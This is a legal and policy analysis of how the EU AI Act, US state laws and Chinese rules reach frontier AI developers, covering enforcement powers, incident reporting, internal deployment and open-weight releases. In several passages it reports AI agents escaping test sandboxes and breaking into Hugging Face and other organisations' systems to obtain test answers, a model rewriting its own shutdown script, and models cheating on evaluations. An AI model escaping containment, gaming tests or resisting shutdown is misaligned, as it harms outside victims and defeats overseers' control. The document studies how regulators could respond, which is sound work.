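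Anthropic could argue that Mythos Preview was a research preview and so fell under the Act's exclusion for research before release. That argument seems weak, because the partners were using the model to repair real products. ENISA's access is a less certain basis for applying the Act's duties, since Anthropic could argue that letting a public agency test a model isn't supplying it to a market.

The question has become less important for later versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the more widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 in the EU, it therefore has to assess and reduce the risks of the shared model, whatever filters it adds. Those duties would still not apply to a developer that sells no version of its model in the EU, which may have been Anthropic's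 position with Mythos Preview in April.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission make an American company share a model with European regulators, a power it has been able to use since 2 August. The Next Web wrote in June that the Act had no such mechanism, but the power was already in the Act, although the Commission could not yet use it. Article 92 is one of four increasingly severe powers over providers of general-purpose models.

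Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline. The AI Office sent its first requests in the autumn, including to OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

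**Evaluation and access (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model itself if the information it has received isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights and the computers that host it, and allows access as deep as the provider's own employees have. The provider mustn't impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the tests.

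The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring. A company that could read the testers' questions might learn which European systems worried them, or prepare its model for the next test. European officials had to bargain over such terms for ENISA's access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. If the provider offers to do so voluntarily, the Commission can make the promise binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings and keep a model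 off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the rules.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, refuses information or access, gives misleading answers, or disobeys a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

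A foreign developer can be beyond these powers if it sells a model in the EU but owns nothing there, or if it does not offer the model there at all.

| Power | Model sold in the EU by a company with no assets there | Model not offered in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Works as long as the company wants to keep its customers | Probably no legal basis, though the Commission can ask about other models that the company sells in the EU |
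| Evaluation and access | Same, but the Commission can't take the weights if the company refuses | Probably no legal basis |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Works well for a hosted service, because the company has European customers to lose | Nothing to withdraw |
| Fines | Hard to collect unless the company chooses to pay | Probably no legal basis, and hard to collect in any case |

For a company with no EU assets, losing the market is usually a stronger threat than the fine. Suppose Norvane, the hypothetical developer from earlier examples, has a worldwide turnover of $2 billion, of which $400 million comes from the EU. The maximum fine would be $60 million, or less than two months of its European sales. Norvane might refuse to pay, as Clearview AI did, but it would lose $400 million a year if the Commission then kept its model off the market. If Norvane earned only $5 million a year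 in Europe, it would probably leave the EU market rather than hand over its weights.

Withdrawal is also a poor remedy for this kind of danger. It protects Europeans from a chatbot that gives harmful advice, because they can no longer easily use it. But it wouldn't stop someone outside the EU from using Mythos against a European hospital, and it would take the model away from European defenders. The Commission therefore had good reason to negotiate for access to Mythos rather than ban it, even once it had stronger powers.

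### The 36-person evaluation unit

The Commission also needs people who can use access once it has it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The whole office had more than 125 in April, but many do other work. Rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, and hiring is so slow that some candidates accept other jobs.

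Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, and can pay above standard government rates. By April it had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. British law doesn't require companies to submit their models. The institute gets access by agreement, partly because it has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind whose findings are useful to developers.

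The United States has also relied on agreements. In August 2024 the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A later executive order set up a voluntary framework for deploying frontier models securely. But the American government negotiates from a much stronger position than the British government or the EU, because it can stop these companies from supplying foreigners, as it did in June.

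Agreements help a regulator by letting testers see a model before release, when the AI Act may not yet apply to it, without first settling whether it is on the EU market. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that if the EU has to ask permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, it is merely "queuing" for access. The British institute's experience partly supports this. It was among the first outside the United States to test Mythos, but it reportedly didn't get Mythos 5.1 either. Its good relations with Anthropic also couldn't protect British users from the American directive. According to Fortune (2026), a member of Parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5.

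ENISA got access to Mythos through Anthropic's own programme, and it doesn't supervise model providers under the AI Act. Its tests can help Europeans find and fix flaws, but they aren't an evaluation of whether Anthropic complies with the Act. The Next Web presents the access as an early example of the Act at work and credits Article 55 with letting regulators examine models, but that article contains providers' duties. The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power under Article 92 to examine Mythos, so nobody knows yet how well that power works against a company that resists.

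Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, welcomes access but argues that officials also need to know how a company decided what counts as safe and when to stop testing. Companies don't have to disclose these as decisions, so the essay proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible. This could especially help a unit of 36 people, which can't repeat every test and has to choose which results to check.

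The Commission and ENISA are also working on standard arrangements for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. In May the Commission could not explain in detail how it would prevent unauthorised access to such a model. The platform should make its safeguards easier to explain, which would give developers one less reason to refuse or delay access.

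## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more powerful, unreleased model. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had confined the agents to an environment without internet access, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

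Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed that Claude models had attacked three outside organisations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Meta's Muse Spark also got into an outside system during a test, and that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies.

OpenAI had not released the model, and it had no customers, Hugging Face included. Rules that begin when a company puts a model on the market were therefore poorly suited to these break-ins, none of which depended on a sale.

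### Whether state law required a report

Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, but they define a "critical safety incident" the same way, so a similar breach next year would raise the same problem in all three states.

The definition has four categories. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of them require actual harm, and even loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The remaining category applies only if a frontier model meets three conditions at once:

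- It "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.
- It does so "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- The way it does so "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. But getting out of a closed environment isn't necessarily deceptive, even though it defeats a control. The agents may just have used every available means of solving the task, and the public accounts in July didn't establish whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

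*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, rather than on models outsmarting their developers. This explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's agents, which exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape theirs. Where the explanation is right, the deception condition will usually not be met, even though the victim suffers the same break-in.

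The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skills on a set task in a controlled environment, and as far as outsiders know, it didn't plan for an attack on a real business. OpenAI could reply that "this behavior" means hacking in general, which the test was meant to elicit. But the wording fits deception better, because that is the behaviour the category describes.

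Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in ability, and a breach with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. However, the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The agents did this on a small scale, so California could argue that the breach made a larger attack more likely.

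Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably didn't require OpenAI to report. That seems right, because California would have to establish that all three conditions were met. The test is also a poor one for a reporting duty, because a developer has to decide whether its model deceived it before it knows whether to report, and officials need the report partly to determine whether that deception happened.

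A compulsory report might not have revealed much anyway, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. LaRoche adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Arnold and Llerena list what a useful report would cover, such as how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long the company took to notice the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it.

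At least one earlier incident occurred in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communications during testing that month but let the training continue.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report any incident likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. A company could send a brief notice while it was still containing the incident and give the details later. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable incidents, because events that are surprising now may become routine.

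A trigger that broad could overwhelm a small state office. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and most of those attempts harm nobody. A narrower rule could cover the worst cases by requiring a developer to report whenever its model enters someone else's computer system without permission. The developer could apply this rule without working out what the model intended.

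No federal statute requires developers to report incidents, but the government has asked them to. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The voluntary approach worked in Anthropic's case because the company reported the visa applications to the government itself, but it will work less well for a company that expects to lose customers or investors by reporting.

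### Incident reports under the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

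The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, companies have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. A breach like the one at Hugging Face fits the five-day category much more easily than any of California's categories.

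The EU rules still depend partly on harm, because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki but stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report with the EU, but it isn't clear which obligation it was meeting. The Next Web concludes that no deadline obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete damage.

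OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, so the legal dispute is about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

The EU AI Act probably treats the two models differently because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol but not the other model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act only until a model is placed on the market or put into service. If Sol was on sale in the EU, as OpenAI's main models usually are, the exclusion no longer covered it and the duties in Article 55 applied. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the incident involved no model covered by the Act.

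OpenAI might still dispute how much Sol's involvement matters, because according to its technical report, an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the breach, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Article 55 doesn't set a minimum role that a model must play in an incident before its provider has to report it. A minimum would be hard to apply when several agents work together, so any real involvement should probably be enough to require a report.

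Other lawyers and researchers think the whole incident falls outside the reporting rules. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, argues that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and that the reporting duty depends on access to the market. Huxiu reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions, under which a general-purpose model doesn't include one used for research before release, and a provider is somebody who places a model on the market. These arguments are strong for the unreleased model but weaker for Sol.

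The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. One could argue that the test became a real-world test once the agents reached the internet. But the Act treats real-world testing as something a company sets up to gather data about a system, and an accident doesn't easily fit that description.

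The European Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, covers a model's whole lifecycle. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems incident. The Commission therefore seems to think that a developer can be required to report an escape during testing, although no court has confirmed this.

Suppose Norvane, the hypothetical developer from earlier examples, is testing an agent in country A, and the agent breaks into a hospital's server in Lyon. The table covers the case where the harm is serious enough to report and any model Norvane sells in the EU is a systemic-risk model.

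| Model that Norvane was testing | Does it have to report under Article 55? |
| --- | --- |
| A model it already sells in the EU | Probably, because the testing exclusion ended when the model went on sale |
| An unreleased update of that model | Probably, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model |
| A separate unreleased model, while Norvane sells others in the EU | Disputed |
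| An unreleased model, while Norvane sells nothing in the EU | Almost certainly not |

The disputed case is likely to be common. Developers have the most reason to run dangerous tests on new models, because they don't yet know what those models can do. A company unsure whether to report could also argue that a new model is separate from the ones it sells, and the AI Office would need detailed training records to check this.

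The Code may help with signatories. Kwon and Casper read its reporting commitment as covering a model's entire life, so a signatory would have to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach even if it never released the model. But the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, and it can't create a legal duty for a model that the Act leaves out.

### Models at work inside the company

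A developer can also use a model for real work without selling it. This is called internal deployment, and it differs from testing. A company might test a model for a month to see whether it can write reliable code, then use it to maintain the company's software for a year. Internal models often run with fewer safeguards than those on sale and have access to private code, company servers and other AI systems. They can also help design their successors.

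The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name, but Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering it. These readings are easiest to compare if Norvane, still based in country A, also has an office in Dublin.

- **Putting into service.** The Act covers providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, and its definition includes supplying a system "for own use". Norvane would be covered if it made an internal coding system available to its Dublin engineers.
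- **Placing on the market.** The Act requires a commercial activity, and another EU regulation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. On this reading, giving the Dublin office a system for its work could count as placing it on the market.
- **Deployers in the Union.** The Dublin office could count as a deployer no matter where Norvane built the system.
- **Output used in the Union.** The Act could apply if Norvane ran the system only in country A but its Dublin staff used the results.

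The reading based on "placing on the market" is the weakest. Few people would say a company has marketed a product by giving it to its own staff, and Pistillo acknowledges that this reading removes most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The reading based on "putting into service" is stronger because that term's definition refers directly to a company's own use.

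All four readings require some connection to the EU, so none would apply if Norvane closed its Dublin office and kept the system's results in country A. Companies probably won't move staff for this reason alone, but they could easily restrict a sensitive internal model to employees outside the EU.

These readings mostly concern AI systems, but the duties to evaluate models for systemic risk and report incidents fall on providers of general-purpose models. Article 2(1) covers those models when a company places them on the market, but doesn't mention putting them into service. A developer could therefore accept that the law covers its internal coding system but deny that it has any duties for the model inside it.

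Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97. A model needs tools, permissions and other components before it can do much work inside a company, so the developer normally builds it into a system. Under the recital, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The provider would then have to meet the duties that apply to the model.

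But Recital 97 also contains the exemption for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Norvane could argue that an internal research assistant qualifies. The AI Office could answer that the assistant is essential if Norvane relies on it to build the models it sells. The AI Office has the better argument if the assistant writes much of the next product, but would struggle to make that argument if the assistant only explores ideas.

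Two exceptions for research complicate this further. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" them and put them into service. If any use in AI research qualified, a developer could exclude its most powerful internal models by calling their use scientific research.

Pistillo reads the exception narrowly, mainly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". Kwon and Casper, who draw on that analysis, give an example of a model that would qualify: one that safety researchers train to misbehave in order to study it. A general coding model that speeds up commercial product development should not qualify, because its purpose isn't solely scientific. This reading makes sense, since a model built for many kinds of work wasn't developed specifically for science, even if a researcher uses it.

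Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system is released or put into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends when the company starts using the system internally, not at the first sale. On this reading, testing before internal use is outside the Act, ordinary internal use is inside it under Article 2(1), and systems made only for science stay outside throughout.

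This interpretation would cover much internal use, but it wouldn't clearly cover the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing that model's hacking skills, which is the kind of activity that Article 2(8) excludes. The model would be more clearly covered if OpenAI's staff were already using it for their daily work, especially in an EU office. OpenAI called it a research model, which could mean either that the company was doing research on it or that researchers were using it as a tool.

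### Gaps in both EU and US rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules with California's and New York's laws and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found the same three gaps in all four.

One problem is that it is unclear which internal uses the rules cover. The EU's research exceptions leave this uncertain, and the state laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without meeting the requirements would never apply to a model the developer keeps to itself.

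The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. A company might assess an internal model in January, then train it further on company code every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model could do far more than it could in January, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. Under the Code, a signatory must review its earlier safety case if it has reasonable grounds to believe the case no longer holds, but the signatory itself decides whether it has such grounds. The quarterly summaries in California and New York could also leave out a great deal about a model that changes daily.

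The lack of information is the hardest gap to close. Customers, reviewers and competitors may notice a problem with a model on sale, but only the company's staff are in a position to notice one with an internal model. A regulator can ask for documents only if it knows the model exists. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because a regulator often can't demand the facts that would establish its authority until it has that authority.

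In the EU, signatories to the Code write a detailed report on each model they place on the market. For a model they use only internally, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework. The office may therefore know how a company says it manages risk without knowing what the company's strongest model can do.

The Hugging Face breach became public partly because the victim was outside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI said anything publicly. If the agents had instead broken into another part of OpenAI's own network, no outsider could have noticed, although the failure of control might have been just as serious.

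Regulators in some other industries don't have to wait for an accident to get information. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where on-site government inspectors can see monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit their plans before they begin trials. A register of the largest internal models would be a more modest step. Officials would know which models to ask about, though not whether those models were safe. California and New York could require developers within their jurisdiction to register their models, but the EU would struggle to impose this on a company that sells nothing there.

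### The Commission's inquiries, July to December

The European Commission started with informal contacts. By 1 August it was discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August.

On 29 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first formal requests for information under the Act. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered how they protect their models, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

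The Commission didn't publish the recipients' names. Huxiu includes OpenAI and Anthropic among them, but other reports suggest that those two received their requests later. Virkkunen said that the first round left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests after judging them insufficient.

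In September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the Commission's powers, which include recalling a model, were sufficient. But he told Soares that the AI Office needed more resources and political support to use them.

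A recall would do little about this kind of incident, because the unreleased model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that even if a model were on sale, its provider could say it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code, and clarifying what safeguards regulators could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. These measures would be more useful than a recall because they would change how companies run their tests.

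Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doubted that the Commission's powers clearly extend to models still in testing, since the Act is built like a product safety law. Gori also pointed to the EU's law on liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Regulators could then look at what the developer did to prevent the escape instead of accepting that the escape was unintended. Hugging Face didn't publicly pursue OpenAI and worked with it to repair the damage, so this breach is unlikely to produce a court ruling on liability.

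Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The answer could matter because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at Union level. Hugging Face is an American company, but it has an office in Paris.

The Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was assessing their replies.

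That approach would let the Commission avoid some of the difficulties with incident reporting. It could argue that a company that sells systemic-risk models in the EU must assess the risks of developing them, including insecure test environments. The argument is fairly strong for GPT-5.6 Sol and for any unreleased model that counts as a version of one on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic could still rely on the exclusion for testing if the model is entirely separate.

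OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its conduct in July 2026 would be retroactive. Its duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August, or that a required report was still missing then.

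Legislators could remove part of the uncertainty by amending Article 2(8) so that the exclusion ends when a model under test gets into an outside system. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act should cover risks from the testing phase. The amendment would not affect ordinary laboratory work, and a company could avoid the extra duties by containing its tests properly. To cover developers that sell nothing in the EU, legislators would also have to extend the Act to foreign conduct that causes harm there.

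## Open-weight models published in one country and used in all

On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, so developers anywhere could download, fine-tune and run it (Chang 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to 张 (2026) in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*. Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, and several hosting companies outside China, including Amsterdam-based Nebius, supported K3 from the first day. A European business could therefore use K3 almost immediately, on computers that Moonshot doesn't control.

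Moonshot had a practical reason to publish K3's weights, because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. It had stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies supply that capacity.

K3's licence allows modification and commercial use. Its main restriction is that a company selling access to the model, or fine-tuning of it, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Huxiu points out that this threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so a large cloud company could need an agreement before earning anything from K3. Moonshot has discussed taking a share of up to 30% from hosts such as Microsoft. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer,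 published its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions.

### What China requires of the developer

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts access through an API as a service, but the Measures don't mention publishing weights.

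Moonshot must therefore train the Kimi chatbot it runs in China on lawfully obtained data and keep prohibited content out of its answers. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. A Chinese company that downloaded K3 and offered it to the Chinese public would have the same duties for its own service. But the Measures don't require Moonshot to assess what somebody in Portugal could do with the weights. Article 20 covers only cross-border services coming into China, which the authorities can block if the services break Chinese rules.

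The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI. It provides for research support and stronger risk monitoring, but does not require developers to pass a test before publishing a model.

The service rules influence the weights indirectly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A user in Europe may therefore notice the effects of Chinese censorship, but this censorship does little to prevent hacking or weapons development.

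Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, and infers that officials considered K3 an acceptable risk. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for both openness and security in the same speech, and Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them. A cyber threat to Chinese interests might change the policy. Analysts quoted that month in Shen (2026), *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought new rules might be imminent. As of early December, China doesn't appear to have adopted any specifically for published weights.

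DeepSeek's own policy, published on 3 December, requires one approval for offering a model on its hosted service and another for releasing the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a risk-management framework. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. The comparison makes sense because a new model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify.

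A recent test shows why the two approvals should be separate. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. Anyone who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters. However, DeepSeek's policy is voluntary and does not bind Moonshot.

### The open-source exemption in EU law

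Uploading a model to a public hub for direct download counts as placing it on the EU market, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. Moonshot is therefore a provider under the AI Act even if it has no office or paying customer in Europe. If K3 qualified as open-source, Moonshot wouldn't have to document the model for the AI Office or for companies that build on it, and it wouldn't need an authorised representative. The European Commission sets three conditions:

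- The licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider doesn't monetise it.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.
- The model does not carry systemic risk.

Monetisation includes more than charging for the weights. A provider also loses the exemption if users need its paid technical support, if it offers the model on a platform that earns money from advertising, or if it collects personal data for purposes other than security. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

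K3 probably doesn't meet the licence condition, because large hosts must negotiate an agreement and may have to pay. DeepSeek's V4-Pro meets it with an MIT licence.

K3 probably carries systemic risk too. With 104 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP,

so K3 would reach the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives 36 trillion for a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Moonshot used as many, K3 took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of the 10^26 in the American state laws and South Korea's decree.

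The exemption exists because open models help research and because publishing a model already reveals much about it. Neither reason justifies exempting a model that could help with a serious cyberattack. The model is just as capable after publication, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Recital 112 of the Act adds that making a provider comply may be harder after an open release, so the Commission needs to know about the model beforehand.

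If K3 is in the systemic-risk class, Moonshot must reduce the model's risks as well as assess them. For a hosted model, it could filter requests and close the accounts of suspicious users. Before publishing weights, it can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or decide not to publish. The first two measures can fail because a user can supply the missing data or remove the refusals with further training.

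### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europeans from its licence. Meta did this with Llama 4, released in April 2025. Its terms for multimodal models, which include all Llama 4 models, grant no rights to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. But end users in the EU may use products that contain the models. A software company in Texas can therefore build Llama 4 into a product and sell it in Spain, while a Spanish competitor can't lawfully use the same weights.

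Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that has clearly excluded the EU market is not the provider there. If another company builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. Meta's terms don't clearly meet this test, because they exclude European licensees but let products based on Llama 4 reach European customers. So Meta would probably still be the provider if the Texas company sold its product in Spain.

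If Meta's terms do count as an exclusion and the Spanish company ignores them, it would breach those terms and also become the provider of a model it didn't train. It would have to document the training process and summarise the training data, but Meta alone has most of that information. The exclusion would move these duties from Meta, which is best able to meet them, to a company that can't. That gives European firms a strong reason to avoid the model, but does little for safety if they use it anyway.

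K3's main restriction concerns revenue, so this problem doesn't arise in the same way. If a company in Munich builds K3 into software for insurers, Moonshot remains the provider of the model and the Munich company is the provider of the system. The Munich company would still depend on Moonshot for documentation, and would have little to show its customers without it. It would become a model provider only if it retrained K3 heavily enough to meet the one-third rule.

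### Withdrawal and recall after copying

The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act defines these terms only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from users or disable it. For K3, withdrawal could mean that Moonshot removes the files from Hugging Face or blocks European downloads. A recall would have to reach every private copy. Moonshot has no complete list of who holds those copies, and it can't disable them remotely because a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer.

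Many copies probably exist. Chinese open models have had more than 10 billion downloads, according to Chinese ministry figures in People's Daily Online, a state outlet. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that these models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one company's software may fetch the same files many times. But somebody could share a model again from a single surviving copy.

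A European regulator still has some leverage over businesses that distribute or use the model:

| Who has the weights | What European authorities can do | What they can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Order it to stop supplying the EU, and fine it | Use of existing copies |
| A hosting site such as Hugging Face | Ask it to remove the files or block European downloads | Copies on other sites |
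| A cloud company such as Nebius | Ask it to stop offering K3, or use other laws to stop illegal uses | Customers moving to a host outside Europe |
| A company that sells a product built on K3 in the EU | Apply the rules for AI systems, and order an unlawful product off the market | Sales of the product elsewhere |
| A person with a private copy | Prosecute crimes committed with it, if the person is within reach | Use that nobody detects |

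The word "ask" in two of these rows reflects a gap in the Act. The Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw a model apply to its provider. The Act also has duties for distributors, but it defines a distributor as someone who supplies an AI system, so a site that only stores weights doesn't clearly qualify. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to act on notices of illegal content, which might include weights published in breach of the AI Act, but this interpretation is untested.

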